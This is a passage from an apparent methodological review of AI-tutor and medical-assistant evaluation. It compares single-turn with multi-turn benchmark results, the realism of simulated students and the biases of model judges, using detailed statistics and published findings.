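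In tutoring, the student's hidden mistake is similar to a diagnosis. In the Python scenario, the role-player's conversation plan includes seeing whether the tutor helps find the mistake. But the LearnLM rubric has the same questions for every scenario, and none is about whether the tutor found this particular mistake. A checklist for each scenario, like those for AMIE, could include one point for discovering that the program counts punctuation as letters and another for getting the student to correct the code. Role-players and reviewers could then check the same facts in the transcript, whatever they thought of the tutor's style. Hanna's checklist could include one point for finding that she multiplies only the first term in a bracket. Only a real student could show whether she would multiply both terms in Friday's test.

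## Experiments that compare single-turn and multi-turn results

Researchers have to test the same assistants in single-turn and multi-turn formats to find out whether conversations show differences that single replies don't. Kumar and colleagues did this with METIS and found opposite patterns for the two systems they compared it with, but the topics and scoring changed as well as the format. The TutorCaseBench team varied the length of the conversation history and saw almost no effect, but each model still wrote only one reply. Several larger experiments come closer to a direct comparison, though most concern programming, mathematics or diagnosis rather than teaching.

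### What has to stay the same

A fair comparison changes only whether the assistant gets the scenario in one turn or over several. Both versions need the same assistants, instructions, content, rubric and judge. They also need the same form of answer, because picking one of four diagnoses is easier than naming one without options. The number of attempts matters as well, since an assistant that can answer after every message has more chances to be right.

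Content is the hardest to hold constant, because "single-turn" can mean two things. The evaluator can send only Hanna's opening message, which doesn't mention how she expanded the bracket, or one long message with everything that might come out in the conversation: her working, her twenty minutes and her wish to solve such equations alone. Most single-turn ratings of tutors use something like the opening message. The experiments with the best controls use the full message, so they measure how much worse an assistant does when it gets the same information in pieces or has to ask for it.

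Such an experiment can have three kinds of result. Suppose assistant A scores 80 on single prompts and B scores 70. If they score 60 and 50 in conversation, both scores have fallen, but the single prompts had already identified the better assistant. If they score 50 and 60, the ranking has changed, and a school that relied on single prompts would have bought the worse assistant. If they still score 80 and 70 but the scores vary less by chance, the conversations distinguish the assistants more reliably. Single prompts can therefore be a good way to choose between assistants even when scores fall sharply in conversation.

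A claim that the format changes how two assistants compare is a claim about

D = (A − B in conversation) − (A − B on single prompts),

which is −10 − 10 = −20 in the example with the changed ranking. D contains the error of both comparisons. If they are independent and equally precise, its standard error is √2 times that of either one, so detecting a given D takes twice as many scenarios as detecting a difference of the same size within one format.

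If a conversation costs five times as much as a single reply, the sample-size formula used for METIS implies that testing with conversations is more likely to detect a difference on the same budget only if the true difference, relative to the spread of the paired differences, is more than √5 (about 2.2) times as large as it is with single replies.

### Eleven tutors and escalating requests

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry, using 3,135 single prompts and 2,820 conversations. Each single prompt combines a school problem with a request that invites bad tutoring, such as a demand for a shortcut. Each conversation starts with an ordinary problem, and five to eight student messages then push the tutor step by step towards the same kind of failure. Three model judges decide by majority vote whether the tutor did harm,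 which mostly means harm to learning. For example, if a student asks whether x = 2 solves an equation, a tutor that replies with the full solution does harm.

According to the paper's abstract, pedagogical failures rose from 17.7% on single prompts to 77.8% in conversations. These figures cover only one of 11 risk categories, the pedagogical relationship, which includes excessive trust in the tutor, dependence on it and emotional attachment. Average harm over all categories rose far less, by about 6 points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics. In the published rates, informational harm, such as invented or misleading science, fell by an average of about 49 points over the three subjects, from 60.5% to 11.9%, and by about 62 points in physics alone.

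Dependence develops over time, so it is plausible that a single exchange rarely shows it. Part of the rise may still come from the way of counting. The physics percentages fit counts that add up to exactly 797 conversations, so each conversation evidently received one verdict, however many replies it contained. If one harmful reply is enough to condemn a conversation, and each reply independently has a 17.7% chance of being harmful, then the chance of a harmful conversation is

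1 − (1 − 0.177)⁵ = 62%

after five replies and 79% after eight, without the tutor getting any worse. But the same calculation would put cognitive harm in physics near 100%, and it rose only from 73.6% to 85.9%. Accumulation can't be the whole explanation.

Rankings changed a great deal. Giving every category and subject equal weight, the published rates produce these averages:

| Model | Harm on single prompts (rank) | Harm in conversations (rank) |
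|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 34.2% (1) | 75.5% (8) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.5% (2) | 63.9% (3) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.9% (3) | 78.6% (9) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 62.3% (4) | 61.8% (1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.1% (9) | 62.3% (2) |
| Mistral 7B | 72.8% (10) | 82.3% (11) |

GPT-5-mini was by far the safest tutor on single prompts but worse than most in conversation. In physics, its rate of motivational harm rose from 33% on single prompts to 98% in conversation, the highest rate of any model. GPT-5-mini alone accounts for more than 40% of the average rise. Llama 3.1 70B moved in the opposite direction, and the rank correlation between single-turn and multi-turn results across all 11 models is only 0.16.

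A school that chose GPT-5-mini for its single-turn results would therefore have been badly wrong about how it responds to persistent students. The number of turns may not have caused the change, because the two formats contain different requests. Perhaps GPT-5-mini detects blunt demands for an answer but not polite ones, regardless of the turn. Judging by the percentages, it also received fewer conversations than the other models in some categories, such as only 46 of the 80 on motivation in physics. The 41-point gap is much too large to be sampling error, but an unrepresentative subset could have contributed to it. Hazra and colleagues could separate these explanations by rewriting each conversation's requests as one long prompt and sending it to the same models.

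The benchmark also measures teaching quality, using different criteria for each format. For single prompts, a model judge checks whether the tutor gives away the answer, challenges the student, stays on topic and is clear. For conversations, it checks whether misconceptions shrink, whether the student can learn more and whether motivation improves. Scores for whether the student can learn more were only 6% to 13%, but there is no single-turn figure to compare them with.

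### One task split over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) compared single-turn and multi-turn results on the same content. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks for programming, database queries, calls to software tools, school mathematics, table captions and summaries, and split each into pieces. In one mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks when Jay will be ready, then mentions the 20 an hour, the 60 and the melting in separate messages. An assistant that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours and then have to correct its answer to five.

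The researchers gave 15 models each task in three forms: the original text, the text split into pieces and listed in one message, and the same pieces spread over several turns. In the multi-turn form, a language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The researchers ran each task ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations in total, and scored all three forms with the same automatic method.

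When the assistant received the reworded pieces as a list in a single turn, its scores averaged 95.1% of those with the original text, so the rewording had little effect. Spreading the pieces over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39%. The true drop may be larger, because the assistant could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

The models often answered too early, made assumptions about missing details, and then kept relying on their first attempt. When the user repeated all the pieces in a final message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 for the original text. Repeating the information recovered only about half of the loss while the earlier wrong answers remained in the conversation.

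Laban and Hayashi call the 90th percentile of a model's scores on a task its aptitude, and the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles its unreliability. From single-turn to multi-turn conversations, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could still do most of the tasks on a good run, but their scores varied more between runs.

For the 13 models with complete results, the gap between the best and worst average shrank from 35 points with single prompts to 24 in conversation, while the variation between runs more than doubled. Because of both changes, the same number of runs would probably distinguish these models less well in conversation. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.95, so single prompts would have been enough to identify which model was generally best, at a lower cost.

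The results on individual tasks were different. When the models had to call software tools, Cohere's Command A scored 98.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 with the original single prompt, but they scored 72.0 and 36.3 in conversation. The single prompts were too easy to reveal this 36-point gap. A multi-turn test may be most useful where assistants already score near the top on single-turn tests.

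Splitting a task across turns doesn't always lower scores. In a seventh task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, and their scores barely changed. The models could translate each new pair without redoing the earlier ones. By the same logic, an advisor may answer five unrelated tax questions as well over five turns as in one, but an advisor building a plan has to revise it if the client mentions a debt late in the conversation.

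The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards and that the accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) adapted 414 of the tasks and tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Accuracy was 91.7% with one message and 55.4% over several turns. On the programming tasks, the three best models lost at most three points. On database queries, however, five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks. Such different models are unlikely to fail at the same rate by coincidence, so something in the split tasks or their scoring may be capping the results.

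Chen and colleagues also added messages that left the task unchanged. Two clarifying questions about a requirement lowered accuracy by a further 4.4 points. When the user proposed a change and then withdrew it, accuracy was 8.1 points lower than in the plain conversation. Students and clients often ask such questions and change their minds, but single-message tests leave out these exchanges.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that the size of the multi-turn loss depended on both the model and the task, and that strong single-turn performance didn't guarantee a small loss. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), extra training raised the score of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on split tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%. A developer who tested only single prompts could miss this kind of improvement.

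### Medical cases turned into conversations

In the split tasks, the user eventually reveals everything, but a patient may not, so a medical assistant also has to ask the right questions. Shreya Johri and colleagues at Harvard and Stanford tested this with CRAFT-MD, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They converted 2,000 written cases from 12 specialties into conversations in which one language model played the patient and another graded the diagnosis. Human experts then reviewed the results.

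Harvard Medical School reports that all four tested models did well on exam-style questions but worse in conversation, where they often failed to ask for important parts of the patient's history. They were also less accurate with open-ended answers than with multiple choice, and less accurate in a conversation than with a summary of one. The summaries are a useful control because they remove the back-and-forth.

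Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, applied the same design to neurosurgery. GPT-4o diagnosed 218 text-based cases five times in each format:

| What GPT-4o received | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| The written case | 89.0% | 78.4% |
| A conversation with the patient | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| A conversation with the patient, plus test results on request | 67.4% | 61.8% |

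With open answers, GPT-4o scored 48 points lower in conversation, but access to examination findings and test results restored 31 of those points. About two thirds of the apparent effect of conversation was therefore due to missing information, such as brain scans, that patients can't report. With multiple choice, access to the results restored less than a quarter of the loss, perhaps because GPT-4o could already tell from the options what to look for.

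The gap between GPT-4o and doctors also depended on the answer format. Ten trainee neurosurgeons held conversations about eight of the cases, a small sample. They were right in 70.0% of the conversations with open answers, compared with 28.3% for GPT-4o, but the two did about equally well with multiple choice. Both formats used conversations, so the number of turns does not explain why the gap was larger with open answers.

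*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) makes the same information available in single-turn and multi-turn versions of 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the single-turn version, the model reads the full case. In the multi-turn version, it gets a one-sentence referral and has up to 50 turns to question the patient and request any test in the original record. Every model was less accurate in the multi-turn version. When the right questions were asked, weaker models closed much of the gap with the strongest models, which suggests that multi-turn accuracy differed mainly because some models gathered information better than others.

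The conversations are easier than real consultations because any test the original doctors didn't order is reported as unavailable, which gives the model a clue. Nori and colleagues removed this clue from their own evaluation.

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a difference that single prompts missed. It tested models on 333 cases written by clinicians, both from a written intake record and in conversation. With the record, two DeepSeek models were practically equal, with V4 Pro diagnosing 63.9% of cases correctly and V4 Flash 64.2%. In conversation, Pro scored 29.4% and Flash 18.0%, a gap too large to attribute to chance. GPT-5.4 did better in conversation, rising from 67.3% to 80.2%. Its lead over V4 Pro was about three points with the record and 51 in conversation.

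These formats also contained different information. The intake record covers symptoms and medical history, but a model in conversation can also order tests, which probably explains how GPT-5.4 improved. DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse needs another explanation, because the model raised 87.8% of the topics that the clinicians considered essential, about as many as the far more successful GPT-6 Astra. But it completed all the required tool calls in only 13.8% of cases. The models also have to record their diagnosis with a tool, so some of the wrong diagnoses may reflect trouble with the software. That would matter much more to a hospital that wants to connect the model to its records than to a patient typing questions into a chat window.

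Other medical results show how much accuracy depends on the simulated patient. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower in conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 65.8% to 26.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 63.5% to 24.7%, so the gap between them stayed at about two points. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports that, for six models on 1,273 cases, ordinary conversations and written cases gave results within six points of each other. Accuracy dropped markedly only when the simulated patients had biased views of their own illness. A conversation with a clear and forthcoming patient may be little harder than reading the case.

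Differences between models can also shrink as a conversation continues. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 17.0 points on the opening question and by 8.8 points two turns later.

### Rating each turn or the whole conversation

None of these experiments measured sensitivity directly. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) measured it for human ratings of pre-ChatGPT chatbots in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. They chose three pairs of chatbots that differed in a known way and expected one of each pair to be better. Paid online workers evaluated the chatbots by several methods. Some compared two possible replies at every turn and continued with the one they preferred, some compared two complete conversations, and others talked to one chatbot, rating each reply and then the whole conversation.

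The table shows how often the workers' preferences favoured the chatbot that the researchers expected to win. At 50%, a method detects nothing.

| How the chatbots differed | Compare replies each turn | Compare conversations | Rate each reply | Rate the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One had a minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| One was 30 times larger | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
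| One had extra training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best for all three pairs of chatbots. The chatbot without dialogue training often wrote replies that didn't fit what the worker had just said, which workers noticed immediately during the conversation. Differences in length were easiest to see side by side. The effect of model size was too small to show up when replies were compared, but it showed slightly in ratings of whole conversations. Smith and colleagues caution that three pairs are too few for a general rule.

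All of these methods used conversations of six turns per speaker, so the study doesn't compare conversations with isolated prompts. Its closest equivalent to a single-turn test is the chatbot's first reply, which always answered "Hi!". That reply was a poor guide to performance in later turns. The largest chatbot did very badly on the first turn against a smaller chatbot from the same family, apparently because it was less likely to return the greeting. Leaving out the first turn raised its win rate against all three chatbots it was compared with.

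A higher win rate doesn't always mean a more sensitive method. The column for comparing replies counts the chatbot that won more turns as the winner of the whole conversation. For the difference in length, this raised the win rate from 67% to 74%, but it also combined five judgements into one. The researchers therefore also estimated how many hours of work each method needed to reach a significant result, which ranked the methods in much the same order as the win rates did.

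Newer systems can also differ more when scored on whole dialogues than on single replies. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* describes a study in which people checked the same dialogues both ways. OpenAI's o3 was right in 93.5% of replies and GPT-4.1 in 90.8%, a lead of 2.7 points. For whole dialogues, the figures were 76% and 62%, a lead of 14 points.

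The larger gap in dialogue scores follows almost entirely from the smaller gap in reply scores, so it doesn't prove that whole conversations reveal more. If a dialogue counts as correct only when every reply is correct, GPT-4.1's five replies per dialogue give an expected score of 0.908⁵, or 62%. The same calculation gives 73% for o3, close to its actual 76%. There were also only 50 dialogues per model, compared with more than 230 replies. Treating the observations as independent, o3's lead is about 1.1 standard errors for replies and 1.5 for dialogues. Neither is convincing evidence that o3 is better, although a patient who follows the advice throughout would care more about the dialogue score.

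To test directly which format is more sensitive, researchers could compare a tutor with a deliberately weakened version of it, such as one that can't use anything the student said earlier. They would spend the same amount on single prompts and on conversations, repeat both tests many times, and count how often each identified the weaker tutor. They would need to try several kinds of weakness, because Smith and colleagues' results suggest that the best format for detecting a forgetful tutor may be poor at detecting one that makes algebra mistakes.

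### What changed in each study

| Study | Level | Ranking | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazra and colleagues | Average harm up 6 to 11 points; informational harm down 49 | Changed greatly, but with different prompts | No direct test |
| Laban and Hayashi | Scores down 39% | Almost the same overall; large changes on some tasks | Probably lower overall; higher where single-turn scores were near the maximum |
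| Chen and colleagues | Accuracy down 36 points | Stronger models too close to rank firmly | No direct test |
| CRAFT-MD | Accuracy down for all four models | No figures in Harvard's summary | No direct test |
| Sangwon and colleagues | Down 28 points with multiple choice and 48 with open answers, before access to test results | Only one model in both formats | Open answers separated doctors from GPT-4o; multiple choice didn't |
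| Ravenda and colleagues | Accuracy down for every model | Gaps depended largely on questioning | No direct test |
| Fang and colleagues | Up for GPT-5.4, down for DeepSeek | DeepSeek models tied on records but not in conversation | Larger gaps in conversation, partly from tests and tools |
| Smith and colleagues | Not comparable across methods | The expected winner usually led | Best method depended on how the chatbots differed |
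| Colonoscopy study | Lower for whole dialogues than for replies | Same order | Larger gap but also more noise |

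## Whether simulated students and model judges match people

Many multi-turn tests use language models both to play the student or client and to judge the result. Either can fail even when the other works. If the model playing Hanna has her understand brackets after any explanation, even a perfect judge will give every tutor a high score. A judge that scores long replies higher will rate assistant A's worked solutions above B's questions, even if the simulated Hanna is realistic.

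*SimulatorArena* tested the model judge first on its own and then with a simulated student. In 450 real conversations, adults worked on a maths problem with one of nine AI models and rated it from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then rated the same conversations. Across 27 combinations of assistant and difficulty, its average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with people's. When GPT-4o also played the student, the correlation fell to 0.61. It rose to 0.77 when the simulated student was given a profile of how a particular person interacts, such as their message length and how often they ask for clarification.

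The simulated student was therefore a serious source of error, and adding the profile removed much of that error. But the researchers extracted each profile from a real person's conversation about the same problem, so an invented persona may work less well.

Real people vary too much for any simulator to match every individual. In 12 of the 34 cases where two people happened to take the same problem to the same assistant, one reached the right answer and the other didn't.

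### Predicting a student's next message

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated students one message at a time. The researchers gave a model a real tutoring conversation up to the student's turn, had it write the student's next message, and compared this with what the student had written. The 1,911 conversations come from Eedi, an online learning platform where trained human tutors help middle school students with multiple-choice maths problems. The researchers kept 382 of them for the final test.

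They compared the messages on six dimensions, with two measures for language. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What the score measures | GPT-4.1, simple prompt | GPT-4.1 with a summary of the whole conversation | Llama 3.1 8B trained on real students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue act | Same kind of message, such as an answer or a request for help | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Correctness | Right or wrong, like the real student | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
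| Errors | Same mistake, when the real student made one | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Knowledge acquisition | Similar change in estimated mastery of each skill | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Language use | Similar meaning / similar wording | 0.55 / 0.16 | 0.60 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.32 |
| Tutor's response | How well the message predicts what the tutor wrote next | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The researchers first trained Llama to imitate students' messages. They then sampled several candidate messages for each turn, scored them on these measures, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones, but this second step added little.

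Prompting GPT-4.1 with a personality profile or an example conversation raised its score for errors only to 0.03. GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model that was told the criteria, was better than the other prompted models at choosing the kind of message (0.58) but reproduced the student's mistake in only 1% of cases.

The prompted models' correctness scores are misleadingly high because both the models and the real students mostly answered correctly. The knowledge scores are also inflated. Scarlatos and colleagues sort the changes in mastery into five groups of equal size and measure how many groups apart the real and simulated changes are. A simulator that always landed in the middle group would score about 0.70.

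Student errors are the most important behavior to reproduce in a scripted test, since a tutor can't find a mistake that the student never makes. GPT-4.1 with the summary is the closest of these methods to a role-player with a written persona, because it was given the student's mistakes in advance. It still reproduced the right mistake less than a fifth of the time, partly because of timing. A persona can specify that Hanna multiplies only the first term in a bracket, but not which message a real Hanna would make that mistake in. A scenario that plans the mistake for a particular turn avoids this problem.

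Three people with experience teaching or tutoring maths checked a sample and found the same pattern. Their figures for errors are consistent with 12 matches out of 49 for GPT-4.1 with the summary, three for the trained model and two for the simple prompt.

Real students wrote 4.1 words per message on average. GPT-4.1, given an example conversation, wrote 10.9, and the trained Llama wrote 2.3, so training made its messages too short. When a tutor asked one student whether they were happy to enter their answer, the student wrote "yes", while GPT-5 mini wrote a punctuated sentence that named the option. The trained models also sounded much the same from one student to the next, whereas some real students were chatty and others sounded helpless throughout.

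Nobody knows what score a perfect simulator would get, because a real student might have written a different message on another day. The method also resets the conversation to the real transcript before each simulated message, so it can't show whether a simulated student stays in character for ten turns.

### Training a simulator for each student

The uniformity might go away if each simulated student were trained separately. For *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built separate simulators of 60 real people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students. One person's records are too few to train a model from scratch, so they trained in two stages. For maths, they first trained a small model on 23,400 records from 200 students, which taught it common mistakes and how guidance changes an answer. They then trained separate copies of that model, each on about 150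 records from one student.

| Subject | Matches the person's own response: GPT-5.4 / StudentSim | Gives the correct response after guidance: GPT-5.4 / StudentSim |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 / 0.515 | 0.719 / 0.907 |
| English writing | 0.514 / 0.562 | 0.595 / 0.642 |
| Maths | 0.612 / 0.638 | 0.710 / 0.918 |

In chess, StudentSim predicted a player's actual move more than twice as often as GPT-5.4. Maia2, a program built to predict human moves, came much closer to StudentSim, with an accuracy of 0.454, but it can't take a tutor's advice as input. In maths, StudentSim correctly predicted about 26 more answers out of 990 than GPT-5.4 did. That small gap, from only 15 students, is weak evidence that StudentSim's extra training helps in maths.

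Only the first column of scores compares the simulators with real behaviour. The second measures whether the simulator reaches the correct answer after reading guidance, whatever the real student would have done. A simulated Hanna who understood every hint immediately would get full marks on this second score, and TutorMoments had to stop measuring learning because its simulated pupil understood hints too easily. In chess and maths, a language model also wrote the guidance. Yang and colleagues chose correct answers as the target because they wanted to train tutors, and a tutor can't learn from a student that ignores all guidance. They would need real students' second answers after the same guidance to know whether the simulators respond realistically.

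One chess tutor was trained with StudentSim as the student. Competitive players judged 67 of its 74 responses free of misleading errors, compared with 53 for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and 56 for the tutor before this training. They also rated its guidance slightly higher, at 3.31 out of 5 against 3.08 and 2.99. But the StudentSim version also had two additional training signals, which penalised false statements about the board and rewarded the intended teaching style. These could explain its better accuracy and much of its lead on personalisation, so the result doesn't show how much a more realistic student contributed.

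### Students who guess, get stuck or wander off

Meng and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors*, tested whether simulated students can also be bad students. They sorted sessions from learning software into five states, using rules based on earlier research:

| State | Main signs |
|---|---|
| Engaged | No gaming or wheel-spinning, and little time off task |
| Gaming the system | Wrong answers within two seconds, or rapid use of hints to get the solution |
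| Wheel-spinning | More than ten attempts at a skill without three correct answers in a row, or more than eight with under 35% correct |
| Off-task | A pause of 5 to 30 minutes within a session |
| Mixed | Overlapping or unclear signs |

Two people labelled 100 real sessions from summaries of the logs, without seeing the rule-based labels. They agreed on 84 sessions, and the rule-based label matched theirs in 68 of those. The rules were weak at identifying gaming. Of the 21 sessions they labelled as gaming, people labelled only nine as gaming and seven as wheel-spinning. A student who quickly gets everything wrong and asks for hints may be cheating or desperate, and the log looks much the same either way.

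The researchers then compared two main ways of simulating these students. They prompted GPT-4o with a description of the state, and they trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 38,039 examples from real logs. Both models generated a session step by step, including whether each answer was correct, how many hints the student used and how long the student took.

The trained model's response times were closer to real ones, with half the distance between the simulated and real distributions (0.50 against 1.00 on a logarithmic scale). Telling the model which state to simulate also brought its share of correct answers closer to that of real students. The gap fell from 0.54 to 0.20 for gaming students and from 0.51 to 0.18 for wheel-spinning students.

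However, when a classifier tried to identify which state the simulated student was playing from its behaviour, it was right only 30.4% of the time for the trained model, compared with 76.2% for GPT-4o. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Changing some of the trained model's correct answers to wrong ones afterwards raised its figure to 45.2%, but this changed the output without improving the simulated student itself. The two simulators use different underlying models, so training may not be the only reason for the difference.

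GPT-4o's clearer states could be caricatures, since even people struggled to tell gaming from wheel-spinning in real logs. But an evaluator who wants to know how a tutor handles a stuck student needs one who is recognisably stuck. For that purpose I would choose the caricature over a realistic student whose state is barely visible. I would use the realistic student to estimate average performance. The review by Adak and colleagues includes an analysis that reaches a similar conclusion, that a simulator valid for one use may not be valid for another.

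### Stable tutors or an insensitive test?

Meng and Lin had five tutors each hold 40 conversations with every kind of student, first for ten turns and then, in a separate set, for 20. GPT-4o-mini rated relevance, scaffolding and how well the tutor re-engaged the student, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 1. The tutors ranked in the same order with engaged and disengaged students, and at both lengths. Scores differed between student states by only about 0.01 to 0.03, far below the 0.10 the researchers had set as the threshold for a meaningful difference.

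The test clearly measures something consistent about the tutors. If all five were equally good, two independent rankings would match completely only once in 120 tries. But GPT-4o-mini scored both sets, so the test could be measuring a writing style that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

The small effect of student state is harder to believe. If the three ratings count equally, a change of 0.02 means one rating moved by one point in about a quarter of conversations. A student who guesses every two seconds needs different help from one who is working steadily, and it would be surprising if all five tutors helped both almost equally well. The judge also overrated conversations with disengaged students slightly more than those with engaged ones, which would hide part of any real drop.

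The choice of simulator matters here too, but the paper's main text doesn't name the one that played the students in these conversations. If it was the trained model, the five kinds of student behaved almost alike, so one would expect stable scores. It is also unclear how well a tutor can detect a two-second guess or a ten-minute absence in a text conversation.

The study gives reasonable evidence that the ranking is stable under one judge, but not that tutors cope well with disengaged students. Testing a deliberately bad tutor, one that repeats the same explanation whatever the student does, would help settle this. If it scores as well with wheel-spinning students as with engaged ones, the test is insensitive to how tutors handle disengagement.

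### Two judges, and then people

Meng and Lin had a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, score 200 of the conversations. The two judges' rankings of the tutors had a correlation of 0.80, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.48. With five tutors and no ties, a rank correlation of 0.80 means that the judges put two pairs of adjacent tutors in opposite orders, so they must have disagreed about which tutor came first or which came last. A school choosing the top tutor could have chosen a different one depending on which judge it used.

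Human raters agreed well with each other, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of relevance had a correlation of 0.33 with theirs. After the researchers rewrote the criterion, the correlation rose to 0.61. The improvement shows that much of a judge's disagreement with people can come from its instructions. The gain may be somewhat overstated, though, because the paper doesn't mention testing the new wording on new conversations. Agreement on the overall score reached 0.82, just short of the researchers' target of 0.85.

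Model judges seem to recognise kindness more reliably than useful teaching. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), eight people with experience of tutoring maths rated the same replies as a model judge. The rank correlation between their ratings and the judge's was 0.79 for how caring a reply was and 0.54 for how useful it was. SIT-Eval's judge was also more accurate when assessing responses to feelings than when assessing whether the tutor revealed information.

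Percentage agreement can make judges look better than they are. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with human preferences on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best by κ, matched people in 85% of the comparisons that people didn't call a tie, but its κ was only 0.51. The researchers attribute the difference to chance agreement, but a one-in-three chance of agreeing would still leave a κ of about 0.78. The rest of the difference is probably due to ties, which κ apparently includes.

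A judge that suits one task may fail at another, and a tutoring judge needs both to match people's preferences and to pick correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges at matching preferences but 20th at picking objectively correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research in which model graders marked essays lower than people did. This kind of disagreement matters less if the judge is equally strict with every assistant, because the strictness cancels out when an evaluator compares two of them. The strictness can still affect turns to success, since a slightly stricter judge could score a reply below METIS's threshold of 1.6.

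### Length, layout, order and self-preference

A bias toward longer replies would hurt assistant B, whose questions are shorter than A's worked solutions. Norman and colleagues found almost no such bias. The correlation between a reply's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, got a very different result by pairing 50 answers with longer versions that added mostly filler. Soumik's score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

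| Judge | Preference for longer version | Preference for formatted version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Norman and colleagues' study also included all five judges, so the different methods are the most likely reason for the conflict. Ordinary pairs differ in accuracy, tone and much else as well as length, so a simple correlation can miss a length preference that appears when the content stays the same. For tutoring, I would give more weight to Soumik's result, although 50 pairs is a small sample.

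Layout had an even larger effect. Four of the five model judges chose headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content in 73% to 97% of cases. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Such judges could score a tutor that writes to a child in plain sentences below one that sends an outline.

Order bias varies widely between judges. When Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the reply in a given position almost exactly half the time. Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from half, and the much newer GPT-5.4 was eight points away. Qwen was also extremely consistent over repeated runs (reliability 0.992), because it kept making the same mistake. Soumik found hardly any order bias, but used pairs of identical replies, which a judge can call a tie.

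Scoring a single conversation doesn't avoid the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges favour scores listed in particular positions in the rubric. This held for six judges on four datasets, and the preferred position depended on the model. Hanna's tutor could therefore get a different mark if the rubric listed 2 before 0. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), score labels also distort the scores judges give, and small changes of wording can shift a safety judge's verdict even when the behaviour hasn't changed.

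Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, is the hardest of these biases to measure. A model may prefer its own text because that text is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. People's ratings can help separate self-preference from a real difference in quality. If a judge gives its own model 8.5 and a rival 7.5, but people give them 8.0 and 7.4, the judge has overrated its own model by 0.5 and the rival by 0.1. The 0.4 difference suggests self-preference. *SimulatorArena* checked five judges and found no sign of it, and Soumik found that judges didn't uniformly favour their own developer's models. Evaluators should still check for it, particularly in a design like Meng and Lin's, where the second judge was also one of the tutors.

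### Why a panel keeps its shared bias

Averaging several judges' scores removes only errors that differ between judges. If three judges overrate A's long solution by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 points, their average overrates it by 0.3, and a hundred similar judges would do no better.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. An error means disagreeing with the majority of those people. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

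n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, that is 9/4.13, or 2.18. However many judges join, n can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Three judges with the same correlation, as many as Kumar and colleagues used for METIS, would be worth 1.7.

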